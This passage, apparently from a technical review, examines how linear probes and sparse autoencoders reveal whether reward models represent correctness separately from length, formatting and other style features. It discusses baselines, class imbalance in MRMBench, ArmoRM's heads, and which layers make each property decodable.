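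This experiment changed the whole network, a RoBERTa model from 2019, whereas a probe does not change the hidden states. Balancing a probe's training data can change which information the probe uses, but it cannot remove the rest from the reward model. The study also suggests that a network keeps whatever helps with its training task, so a reward model trained on data in which style and correctness go together may retain both.

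### Do similar scores mean the same feature?

Testing a probe on another domain can expose a reliance on clues specific to its training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out requests from the same data sets but fell almost to zero on some new ones. A simple classifier based on word counts also usually exceeded 95% on the original data. When the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", the probes still classified most of the requests as harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. Accuracy recovered to at least 82% when the researchers paraphrased the harmless requests, so the phrasing had caused most of the errors.

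A probe's success in a new domain is weaker evidence that it tracks correctness if the same shortcut works in both domains. A length-only probe that scores 80% in mathematics will also score 80% in code if correct programs are longer to the same degree. The most useful new domain is one where the link between length and correctness disappears or reverses.

Poor transfer is ambiguous too, because the hidden states may lack a general direction or the probe's training may have failed to find it. Ying and colleagues trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds, including empirical facts, logic and fiction. These probes transferred well between the five kinds but scored only about 0.55 AUROC on answers that a language model had changed to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them, so the hidden states did contain a general direction that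 training on one domain had missed.

Yao and colleagues found that probes can detect different things even when they transfer well between data sets. They trained probes to separate rhetorical questions from requests for information, using one data set from Twitter and another from Reddit. Probes trained on either data set reached an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on the other. But a transferred probe and one trained on the target data often ranked the same texts very differently.

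Agreement was measured as the number of texts in the top 20% of both rankings, divided by the number in the top 20% of either. The result was often below 0.2, so the two top groups often shared fewer than a third of their texts. Two random groups of that size would share a fifth on average. The directions also differed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 would mean the same direction.

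The highest-ranked texts help to explain this. On the Reddit data, the direction learned from Reddit favored long arguments partly organised by rhetorical questions. The direction learned from Twitter favored short interjections such as "Wait, what?", though one of its top three texts was labelled as a genuine request for information. The top 1% of texts averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction, compared with 58.5 for the whole data set. Length may therefore have influenced both rankings, although each top 1% contains only about ten texts.

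Two "correctness probes" trained on a reward model may each have an AUROC of 0.8 but detect different things. One might respond to valid reasoning and the other to the confident tone of a finished solution. Comparing their rankings and reading the texts each ranks highest takes little work and can reveal the difference.

### Baselines

Researchers can compare a probe with a surface baseline, which is a classifier that receives only simple measurements of the text. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes two such baselines. One uses the frequencies of 150 function words, and the other uses token count, number of sentences, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and punctuation. For a reward model, a researcher would add counts of headers, bold text and lists. If the baseline predicts correctness as well as the probe does, the probe gives no evidence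 that correctness can be decoded beyond style.

The advantage of hidden states over a simpler baseline varies a great deal between studies. In Di Cicco's programming tasks, prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657 and the hidden states gave 0.881. The probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from every entry of the hidden state. This rules out a simple length effect but not task difficulty, which may affect the hidden states in many other ways. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a stronger baseline that included the question's category. Over that baseline, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most three percentage points, which was within the noise.

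On grade-school mathematics, Kirin found that length features alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.687. Hidden states reached 0.745, and adding them to length and token confidence raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.797. In a later check on other problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 new tokens, but with a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that he could score were correct. The shorter limit had cut off many of the "incorrect" answers, so the correctness labels partly depended on length.

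Comparing a probe with classifiers that read the text itself is a stricter test than comparing it with counts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities a request calls for on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on words, phrases or sentence embeddings. Hidden states can therefore contain information that these text classifiers miss. But in Kirin's logic puzzles, a fine-tuned language model that read the same tokens did about as well as the probe.

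Researchers can also train the same probe on other networks. An untrained network with random weights still carries some information about words and length, so a probe's success on it shows how much can be decoded without training the network. The pretrained language model behind a reward model shows what was decodable before preference training. Ying and colleagues compared pretrained and chat models in a similar way. They trained probes on four kinds of true and false statements and tested them on answers changed to agree with a user. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained Llama 70B but 0.62 in its chat version. Studying the chat model alone would not have revealed this drop.

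Control tasks address a different worry, that the probe has learned the task by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and trained probes to predict it from the hidden states of an older language model, ELMo. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on a real task, identifying parts of speech, minus its accuracy on the random one. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about the representation.

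*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because giving each word a fixed random label makes an unnatural task, which a pure memoriser solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as the probe, since it fell substantially when the model was randomly initialised. The method has a further limit for reward models, because random labels are unrelated to length. A probe that detected only length would do badly on the control task and well on "correctness", so it would look highly selective.

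### Removing length and testing again

Null-space projection is another check. A researcher finds a unit direction p for length, replaces each hidden state h with h − (p·h)p, and tests whether correctness is still decodable. One projection may not remove all the information about length, because other directions can also contain it. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore introduced iterative null-space projection, which trains a new classifier after each projection and removes its direction too. In Fein and colleagues' tests, one projection reduced the AUROC for length from 0.996 to 0.509 in one reward model but only from 1.000 to 0.770 in another.

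The check can mislead when length and correctness go together in the data used to find p. He and colleagues prove that removing all linear information about one label then either destroys the linear signal for the other or leaves the first decodable within the classes of the other. In the worked example, suppose that after the removal, long and short correct responses have the same average hidden state, a, and long and short incorrect responses have the same average, b. Long responses then average 0.8a + 0.2b and short ones 0.2a + 0.8b. For length to be undetectable overall, these must be equal, which is possible only if a = b, and then the difference between correct and incorrect responses has disappeared too.

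A fall in a correctness probe's accuracy after such a projection therefore doesn't show that the probe relied on length. He and colleagues solve the problem by removing the differences within each class instead. For reward models, this means finding the length direction separately for correct and incorrect responses, or from content-matched pairs.

### What a claim about "a correctness feature" needs

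The correctness labels should come from unit tests or reference answers, and the researcher should check that cut-off responses don't make the labels depend on length. She should choose which layer to probe without using the test data, and keep all responses to the same prompt on one side of the split between training and test data. The probe should outperform classifiers that use length, formatting, question difficulty and the text itself.

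Accuracy on conflicting responses is the most important result, so the test set needs enough of them to measure it precisely. If a researcher holds out a fifth of the 1,000 responses in the worked example, the test set contains only about 40 conflicts, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points. With 400 conflicts, the margin is about five points.

A probe that tracks correctness should also work in a domain where correct answers have a different typical style, and a probe retrained in that domain should give its highest scores to mostly the same responses. Showing that preference training produced the feature requires comparing the reward model with the pretrained language model. If some of this evidence is missing, a narrower description is more accurate, such as "a direction that separates passing from failing programs in this data set".

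## What can be read from a reward model's final representation?

Researchers can train a probe on the vector that the reward head receives and see what that vector contains beyond the score. Huo and colleagues did this for dozens of models in the MRMBench benchmark. Their probes were far more accurate for style than for correctness, but most of that difference comes from how common each label is.

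### Six probes on one hidden state

MRMBench has six tasks. The harmlessness task uses PKU-SafeRLHF, which grades the harm in a response from 0 to 3. The other five use HelpSteer's human ratings, from 0 to 4, of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, Huo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state at the top layer, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses. The test sets have 1,000 responses for harmlessness and 1,038 for each of the others.

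The Easy version has two classes per task. Correctness ratings of 0 to 2 count as incorrect and ratings of 3 or 4 as correct, and the same cutoff separates succinct from verbose responses and basic from expert ones. The Hard version has three classes, which for correctness are 0 to 2, 3 (mostly accurate) and 4 (fully correct).

On Easy, accuracy ranges from 85% to 91% for complexity and from 72% to 82% for verbosity, but only from 59% to 77% for correctness. At face value, the final hidden state represents style more clearly than correctness.

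### How often is the commonest label right?

Eleven of the 35 models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, and seven score exactly 82.2% on verbosity. Unrelated models would rarely get identical scores by chance, but a classifier that always predicts the most common label would have the same accuracy on every model, whatever the hidden states contain.

Huo and colleagues merged ratings partly to balance the classes, but their appendix shows that the training data remained uneven. The larger class makes up 86.6% of the complexity data, 75.2% of the verbosity data and 60.4% of the correctness data. They don't give the balance of the test data, but it is fairly easy to infer from the scores.

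Two small reward models, RM-Gemma-2B and one built on OpenLLaMA 3B, score almost the same on all six tasks. UltraRM-13B has these scores too, though five appear to be printed in the wrong columns. RM-Gemma-2B scores 71.7% on both the Easy and Hard versions of helpfulness, and the top class (ratings of 3 and 4) is the same in both. Its harmlessness scores, 54.5% on Easy and 45.5% on Hard, add up to exactly 100%. All of this would follow if its probes gave every response within a version the same label, which for harmlessness would be "harmful" on one version and "harmless" on the other.

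The table uses RM-Gemma-2B's Easy scores as the accuracy of always giving the commonest label. It leaves UltraRM-13B out of the last column.

| Task (Easy) | Commonest label | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Best of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.1 | 75.3 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 69.4 | 72.6 | 77.2 |
| Coherence | 72.5 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 72.7 |
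| Complexity | 90.9 | 89.1 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

If these rates are right, no probe predicts verbosity more accurately than always guessing the most common label, and the best probe for complexity beats that baseline by only about three responses out of 1,038. For correctness, probes beat the baseline on only two models, both from the URM series, with accuracies of 75.6% and 77.2%. The high accuracies for style on Easy are therefore almost no evidence of what the hidden states contain. The probes clearly decode only harmlessness.

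A probe can score below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label even when the representation contains information about correctness. A probe that recognised 70% of the correct responses and 70% of the incorrect ones would have learned something, but its accuracy would be 70%, less than the 74.5% from labelling every response correct. AUROC would have distinguished this probe from one that had learned nothing, because it doesn't depend on the balance of the classes.

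The Hard version allows a somewhat better comparison. By the same reasoning, the largest of its three classes holds about 47% of the test responses for correctness, 53% for complexity and 62% for verbosity. These shares imply average ratings of about 1.7 for complexity and 2.0 for verbosity, which match the averages that *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports for the successor to HelpSteer. The original HelpSteer averages are well below these, at 1.44 and 1.53. So the inferred shares are probably about right, and MRMBench's ratings probably come from HelpSteer2, although the MRMBench paper cites HelpSteer.

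On Hard, the probes for URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B score 52.1% on correctness, 60.5% on complexity and 70.1% on verbosity. They make about 9% fewer errors on correctness, 16% fewer on complexity and 21% fewer on verbosity than always predicting the most common label would. Style is still easier to read from the representation than correctness, but by a much smaller margin than one would expect from the Easy scores.

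Even this margin may be too large. About 40% of the responses used to train the correctness probes were incorrect, compared with about 25% of the test responses, so the probes probably learned to predict "incorrect" too often. Training was also short, with one pass through the data in batches of 128, or only about 100 updates per classifier. Because the learning rate was also low, training may have ended before some probes could detect information that was present.

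### What was there before reward training?

GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B is a reward model trained from the chat model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, so comparing the two can show what reward training adds. For harmlessness, a probe on the chat model scores 26 points higher than always guessing the most common label, and a probe on the reward model scores 36 points higher. Roughly seven tenths of the reward model probe's gain over that baseline was therefore achievable before reward training.

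The Easy scores for verbosity and correctness also rise by about three points, but neither ends above the score from always guessing the most common label. A probe could produce the same rise by guessing that label more often. On Hard, correctness rises from 46.5%, just below that baseline, to 51.5%, about four points above it, while verbosity rises only from 61.9% to 63.0%. Reward training may have made correctness easier to read, and more so than verbosity, but the evidence is one pair of models and a difference of about 50 test responses.

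The chat model is an imperfect baseline in any case, since Meta had already used human preferences to train it.

Other studies also found that language models can hold a good deal of evaluative information without reward training. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues) tested models from four families on six data sets and found that linear probes predicted preferences more accurately than the models' own written verdicts. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found rich evaluative signals in the hidden states of small language models that are weak at writing answers.

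### What does a correctness rating measure?

A probe trained on human ratings can only be as specific as the ratings. Under the guidelines behind MRMBench's labels, a response gets a 4 for correctness only if it is accurate and includes all necessary details. A short, accurate answer can lose points for omitting some of them, so the correctness label is legitimately related to length.

Raters also hardly distinguished correctness from general quality. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.943, so a probe for one would be hard to tell from a probe for the other. Raters are less likely to have simply rewarded length, since helpfulness has a correlation of only 0.06 with verbosity and 0.08 with the number of characters. But nobody rated tone or formatting, so a confident manner or a tidy layout could still have raised the correctness ratings. Because the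 raters lacked programming expertise, the developers also filtered out prompts containing code, one of the domains where correctness is easiest to check.

Rater agreement suggests that noisy labels are not why correctness seems harder to read. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.79 for correctness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity. This comparison somewhat favors correctness, because the developers removed prompts on which raters disagreed strongly about helpfulness, and correctness is closely correlated with helpfulness.

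### Do better probes predict better-trained language models?

Huo and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts how well a reward model works for training a language model. They trained ten reward models, one for each combination of two Llama models and five amounts of preference data between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Probe accuracy on each of the six dimensions correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained language model beat the original.

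For overall quality, the correlation was 0.89 for MRMBench, 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. With only ten reward models, the gap between 0.89 and 0.78 could easily be due to chance. The ten models also differ mainly in size and in the amount of training data. Increasing either would tend to improve both the probes and the rewards, so the correlation doesn't show that any one decodable property improved the language models.

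The paper's second method, inference-time probing, is meant to show which dimensions a particular reward depends on. It clusters the hidden states of labelled responses for each dimension and measures how far a new response's hidden state lies from each cluster's centre:

d = ‖h − c‖

A small distance to the harmlessness centres, for instance, shows that a response resembles the labelled harmlessness examples. Huo and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness, but the distance formula doesn't contain the reward direction w, so it gives no reason to think so. The harmlessness examples also come from a different data set from the rest, so closeness to their centres may partly reflect the topic of the prompt.

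The distances are still useful as a filter. During PPO, Huo and colleagues discarded responses that were far from every centre because they considered the rewards for those responses less trustworthy. The resulting language model won 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% with ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. In a later test, the win rate was 63.5% with two centres per dimension and 63.0% with a single centre. A single centre cannot separate correct from incorrect responses or verbose from succinct ones, so nearly all the benefit probably comes from discarding unusual responses.

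### Nineteen probes that became a reward model

The reward model ArmoRM consists largely of linear probes. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze an existing Llama 3 8B reward model and fitted 19 linear regressions to its final hidden state, each predicting one kind of rating, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. The frozen model is FsfairX, which scored the autumn-hormone answer above the correct one. ArmoRM and FsfairX have identical scores on every task in MRMBench's Hard version because the benchmark probes the same hidden states in both models.

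A small gating network reads the prompt and assigns the 19 heads non-negative weights that add up to one. Most heads turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity, and non-negative weights would have passed this on to the final score. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head v from each head:

r′ᵢ = (wᵢ − λᵢv)·h

In ArmoRM, each λᵢ is chosen so that the adjusted score is uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference data set. For any prompt, the weighted sum of these heads is again a single direction applied to h, the same final hidden state that FsfairX uses. ArmoRM's direction differs from FsfairX's and depends on the prompt.

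The new direction raised the RewardBench score from 83.6 to 89.0. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on the difficult chat pairs and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell slightly on ordinary chat. Since the hidden states did not change, they must have contained useful information about these preferences that the original reward head did not use. However, ArmoRM used extra labels from eight rated data sets and ten sets of preference pairs.

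An informal analysis tested whether the 19 heads encode what their names describe. A classifier trained on the final hidden state predicted whether each head's score was above its median, and was right 74% to 92% of the time. This isn't evidence that the "safety" head, for example, responds to safety, because high accuracy is nearly guaranteed. Each score is by construction a linear function of that hidden state, so a linear classifier with enough data could recover it almost perfectly even if the head's weights were random. The accuracies probably fell short of 100% because the analysis first compressed each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 50.

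The correlations between heads are more informative. Over 1,600 responses from Anthropic's hh-rlhf preference data, the scores for helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94, and those for complexity and verbosity 0.77. The weight vectors themselves were nearly at right angles on average. These two findings are compatible, because the covariance of two heads u and v is

Cov(u·h, v·h) = uᵀΣv

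where Σ contains the variances and covariances of the hidden state's entries across responses. Suppose one head reads only a length entry and another only a correctness entry. Their weights are at right angles, but if correct responses tend to be longer, the two scores rise and fall together. Separate labels on the heads do not make them separate measurements.

The same analysis compared pairs of HelpSteer2 responses to one prompt whose ratings differed by at least two points on one attribute and by at most one on the others. The verbosity head scored the more verbose response higher in 95% of such pairs, and the correctness head scored the more correct one higher in 64.5%. Guessing would be right half the time in both cases, so an uneven mix of labels cannot explain the gap. The gap is the clearest sign that this hidden state represents verbosity more cleanly than correctness, although it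 comes from one model and at most a few hundred pairs. The correctness pairs may also contain an unusual number of rating mistakes, because correctness and helpfulness ratings almost always move together and in these pairs they don't.

### Information that the output leaves out

If a better direction can improve FsfairX without changing its hidden states, other evaluators' hidden states may also contain information that their scores don't reflect. *JudgeBreak* (2026) compares probes with reward models and GPT-5.4 judges in 95 settings, including summaries, safety and creative writing in various genres and languages. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary language model, averaged 78.1% accuracy on pairs of texts, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge.

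However, the probes had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples of the kind of judgement each setting required. The reward models applied whatever standard they already had, and the GPT-5.4 judge had no examples. Choosing the best layer for each probe also added about eight points, as much as the probes' whole lead. The probes scored highest in only 43 of the 95 settings.

On creative writing rated by experts, the probes reached 96% accuracy and the reward models only 11% to 15%, where chance is around 50%. Reversing the reward models' rankings would give 85% to 89%, so the models evidently distinguished the texts experts liked from those they disliked, but scored the disliked texts higher. When annotators disagreed with one another, both the probes and the reward models stayed near chance, reaching at most about 57%.

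JudgeBreak compares one model's hidden states with other models' verdicts, so it cannot show that any reward model's hidden states contain information missing from its own verdicts. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compares hidden states and verdicts within the same models, using 50 language models that read two answers and name the better one. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better, the verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes on the models' hidden states reached 84.6%.

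Length explains much of that success, since the shorter answer is the better one in 79.9% of these pairs. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the linear effect of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On a subset balanced for length, the probes scored 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%. The hidden states therefore contain information about the better answer that the verdicts don't reflect and the measured surface features don't explain.

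This advantage is much smaller elsewhere. Across eight benchmarks, the probes gained more where length alone better predicted the human label (rank correlation 0.90). On JudgeBench, which pairs correct with incorrect answers to difficult questions, length barely predicts which answer is correct. With results averaged over both orders of the answers, the probes were right 54.8% of the time and the verdicts 54.5%. Probes also brought no advantage on two tasks in which the model rated one answer at a time. Probes can thus correct a judge that gives too much weight to length, but on JudgeBench they recovered hardly any information about correctness that was missing from the verdicts.

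Reward models that output a single number show a similar gap. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a reading from a middle layer had a rank correlation with human labels 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the reward head's score did.

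## At which layers do style and correctness become readable?

In reward models, formatting and length are easiest to decode in the first few layers, although probes can still read length at the top. In ordinary language models, correctness usually becomes decodable only from the middle layers on, and on some tasks hardly at all. No published study seems to have traced both properties through the same reward model. Mukherjee and Sitaram got their better result from a middle layer, so a property may be easier to decode there than in the hidden state that the reward head receives.

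A statement such as "style is in the early layers" may refer to the first layer at which a probe beats its baseline, the layer at which the probe is most accurate, or the layers at which changing the representation of style changes the output. These layers can differ. For example, length could be decodable from layer 2, easiest to decode at layer 12, and affect the reward mainly through layer 20.

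### What earlier language models led researchers to expect

The idea that style comes early goes back to studies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In 2019, Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues found surface properties such as sentence length mostly in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning towards the top. Ian Tenney and colleagues reported a similar order that year.

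It makes sense that style becomes readable at earlier layers of a transformer than correctness does. The first layer receives the tokens themselves, including the asterisks around bold text. Whether a program passes its tests depends on how hundreds of tokens fit together, which takes more layers to work out. But each layer adds its output to a running vector, so a property that is readable at layer 2 may still be readable at layer 30.

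*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites two later studies. One found grammatical features throughout the layers of GPT-2, at depths that varied with sentence complexity. The other attributed some of the reported layer effects to token position and training dynamics.

Surface information also fades unevenly with depth. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify the token being processed. The classifiers did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before declining again near the top.

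The layer at which a property seems most readable also depends on the test data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed every layer of BERT and GPT-2 Small for biased text. On closely matched pairs, AUROC was about 1 at every layer. On mixed text, the best layer was the first or second in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias, and it was never the last.

### The search for Markdown

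Sun and colleagues searched for Markdown features in the six Llama-based reward models from their RM-Bench test. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to write questions with Markdown answers and then delete the markup without changing the wording. After filtering, they kept 500 pairs, split equally among code, mathematics, reasoning and chat. The pairs match closely but not perfectly. In the paper's example, tips for a surprise birthday party, the plain version also loses the two-word heading.

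The researchers passed the hidden states through sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original Llama language model, with 131,072 features for each layer. They averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens of the text except special ones, such as the end-of-text marker. Subtracting the plain version's average from the Markdown version's gives a difference d for each pair, and the feature's score is

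score = mean(d) / (variance(d) + ε)

The mean and variance are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all layers, and ε is a small constant. A feature scores highly if it responds more strongly to the Markdown version, and by a similar amount in every pair.

Most of the 100 highest-scoring features were in layers 1 to 3, and the pattern was similar in all six models. Sun and colleagues searched ten layers, so an even spread would have put only 30 features in those three. Many of the features clearly respond to markup. One in layer 0 activates on any double asterisk, and one in layer 3 activates on the asterisks around bold text. The result doesn't depend much on the synthetic data, since seven of the top ten features stayed the same when the researchers used pairs from RM-Bench instead.

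Sun and colleagues provide good evidence that Markdown is decodable in early layers, but not that it stops being decodable in later ones. They searched only layers 0 to 9 of 32, so they could not have found a Markdown feature in layer 20. They stopped there because the autoencoders reconstructed later hidden states badly. Even within the first ten layers, replacing a hidden state with its reconstruction changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points.

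Changes to the later layers during reward training are unlikely to explain the autoencoders' bad reconstructions there, although Sun and colleagues suggest they do. Their appendix reports that the autoencoders' reconstruction error on the reward model closely matches their error on the original language model, so the autoencoders apparently have the same trouble with that model's later layers.

The scoring formula may also favor early layers. Doubling a feature's activations doubles its mean difference but quadruples its variance, which roughly halves its score. Hidden states tend to grow as successive layers add to them. If feature activations grow as well, later features will score lower even when they distinguish Markdown just as reliably.

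Finding the markup also does not explain the reward. The Markdown version contains asterisks and hash signs that the plain version lacks, and the first layers necessarily represent those tokens in some form. But bold text can affect the score only if information about it moves from the asterisks to the last token, and an average over all tokens cannot show at which layer this happens.

### The search for neurons that follow style

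Shinoda and colleagues examined the last token at every layer of two reward models: FsfairX, which has 32 layers, and GRM, a smaller model built on Gemma 2, which has 26. They use "neurons" to mean individual units inside each layer's components, such as the query vectors that determine where attention goes. For 500 examples from RewardBench, they computed the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and each of five measures of style, such as length and overlap with the prompt. They then plotted which layers contained the 500 neurons with the highest correlations and the 500 with the lowest.

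Most of these neurons were in early layers, except those for overlap with the prompt in FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that this exception may come from summarisation data in the model's training, because a summary naturally repeats words from its source.

Some of the selected neurons may be there by chance, since FsfairX has more than two million neurons and the researchers used only 500 examples. Even if no neuron were related to length, the 500 highest correlations would all be above about 0.15. But chance correlations would be unlikely to cluster in the early layers for nearly every measure and in both models, so the overall pattern is probably real.

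Neurons that track length are mostly in the query vectors, which at the last token can use information from the whole text. Neurons that track the other measures are often in the feed-forward sublayers, which process one token at a time.

Correlating single neurons with a count finds the layers where individual neurons track that count most closely. A later layer could represent length just as accurately through a combination of hundreds of neurons, each only weakly correlated with it. A linear probe could read this combination easily, but a ranking of single neurons would miss it. A high correlation also doesn't show that a neuron affects the reward.

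### Style in later layers

Researchers find features for length most easily in the early layers, but length remains decodable at the top layer, where Fein and colleagues' probes and ArmoRM's verbosity head detected it.

Studies of language models give similar results for other kinds of style. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, tested whether Llama-2-7B-chat represents individual people's writing styles. They took headlines, paper titles and tweets by each person and had another language model write generic versions from the same inputs. A linear classifier distinguished the person's texts from the generic ones with an AUROC above 0.85 at every layer, and the AUROC rose with depth.

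That experiment compares a person's writing with a machine's, so the classifier may have detected human writing in general rather than one person's style. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) instead compares texts by two authors along six dimensions of style, including syntax, vocabulary and tone. Most dimensions were easiest to separate in the middle layers, and tone and perspective peaked between layers 10 and 20. These properties are more abstract than Markdown formatting, so a reward model may not represent a confident or friendly tone in the same layers where Markdown is easiest to detect.

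*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) used separate probes to identify the programming language of a piece of code (form) and the kind of task it performs (meaning). The programming language was almost perfectly decodable at nearly every layer of all three models, but accuracy for the task varied with depth. This supports the view that meaning takes more layers to represent than form, but not that meaning replaces form in later layers. The study doesn't measure correctness, because a working program and a broken one can have the same task label.

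Further training may leave style features in largely the same layers. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied three networks that judge whether two scholarly passages have the same authors. All three started from the same pretrained network and differed only in how they compared passages. At every layer, the researchers used linear regressions to predict features such as average word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words.

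The results were nearly identical across the three networks at each layer. The regressions explained at most about 58% of the variation in word length in each network, and the same share in E5, which had no training on authorship. This suggests that the training on authorship did not create these features, though it is not a strict before-and-after comparison because the other three networks did not start from E5.

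The same is probably true of many Markdown features in reward models. Sun and colleagues found them with a dictionary from the original language model, so that model very likely had them before reward training. Because they used that dictionary, their search could not have found a feature that reward training added.

### Correctness takes more layers

The best layer-by-layer evidence on correctness comes from multiple-choice tests, where the possible answers are fixed and the chance level is known. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict the letter of the correct option from the last token's hidden state, just before the model answers. Their baseline was the accuracy of always choosing the most common letter.

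On two tests of scientific and biomedical knowledge, accuracy rose through the middle and late layers of all three models. On two reasoning tests, one of logic and one of mathematics, it stayed close to the baseline throughout Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The table shows the best layer's accuracy for the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points above the baseline.

| Test | Type | Points above baseline |
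|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 |
| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 |
| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 |

On the reasoning tests, Qwen's accuracy did not rise above chance until about layer 20 of 28. The knowledge and reasoning tests used different prompts, but the gap between them remained when Wang and colleagues ran every test with both prompts.

These low scores don't necessarily mean that correctness is hard to decode in a reward model. The probes measured whether a language model had worked out the answer before writing anything, which is difficult for problems that need several steps. A reward model processes a finished solution with the steps already written out.

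In a second experiment, closer to a reward model's task, Wang and colleagues added either the correct answer or a wrong one to each question and compared the resulting hidden states. These states were generally more alike on the reasoning tests than on the knowledge tests, possibly because wrong answers to reasoning questions are often close to the correct ones and worded similarly. Xie and colleagues likewise found small distances for reasoning pairs in reward models.

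Early layers sometimes seem to represent content when they represent style. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for an emotion and its components at every layer. Probes for some components were most accurate in very early layers, but those probes did badly on later layers. The paper suggests that they had detected something superficial, such as sentence length. If probes for correctness were most accurate in a reward model's early layers, they would also need to be tested on later layers.

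### The same layer at different tokens

The depth at which a property becomes decodable also depends on which token is probed. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) probed Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on four-option school science questions. One probe used the hidden state at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. On easy questions, the model's choice is usually also the correct answer. The probe's accuracy was low in early layers, rose through the middle layers and stayed high through the final layers.

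Another probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose (chance is 25%). At the line break after the last option, it became accurate in the middle layers. At the answer prompt tokens that follow, it stayed weak until the late layers, then improved sharply. When the researchers shuffled the options' letters, they found that the line-break probe had detected the position of the chosen option, while the later tokens represented the letter to output.

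If every response ends with the same end marker, the last token's vector is identical for all responses before the first layer. Neither bold text nor a wrong sum can be decoded from it until attention has brought in information from other tokens. Bold text can be decoded from an average over all tokens even before the first layer. In the two searches in reward models, Sun and colleagues' layers 1 to 3 and Shinoda and colleagues' early layers therefore correspond to different stages of processing, even though the layer numbers are similar.

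### Where a change affects the output

Zhang and colleagues could read personal style at every layer of Llama-2-7B-chat. But adding a style vector to the hidden states to make the model imitate a person usually worked best from around layer 15 of 32.

Wong and colleagues found a sharper contrast with activation patching. They replaced the part of the hidden state that the four-option probe uses with the corresponding part from a run with a different answer. The replacement had a negligible effect on the answer at the line break after the last option, where the model's choice was already decodable, but a large effect at the final token before the answer. Earlier tokens still had some influence, since editing the signal for individual options at their own line breaks changed the answer in some versions of the experiment.

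This effect appeared at different depths in the authorship networks, even though style became readable at the same depth in all of them. Kulumba and colleagues ran each network on a passage by the wrong authors, inserted hidden states from a passage by the right authors at one layer, and checked whether the network now ranked the passages correctly. In the network that compares averages over all tokens, this worked in more than three quarters of cases from layer 10 on. The two that compare tokens individually or in pairs reached that rate only from layer 15 or 16.

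Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference to how each network computes its score. A network whose score depends only on an average has to turn information about authorship into a form that survives averaging, and it does so earlier. A reward head takes a single token instead, so neither depth carries over to reward models. But in reward models too, how the score is computed can affect where the model uses a feature, even if the feature is equally decodable at every layer.

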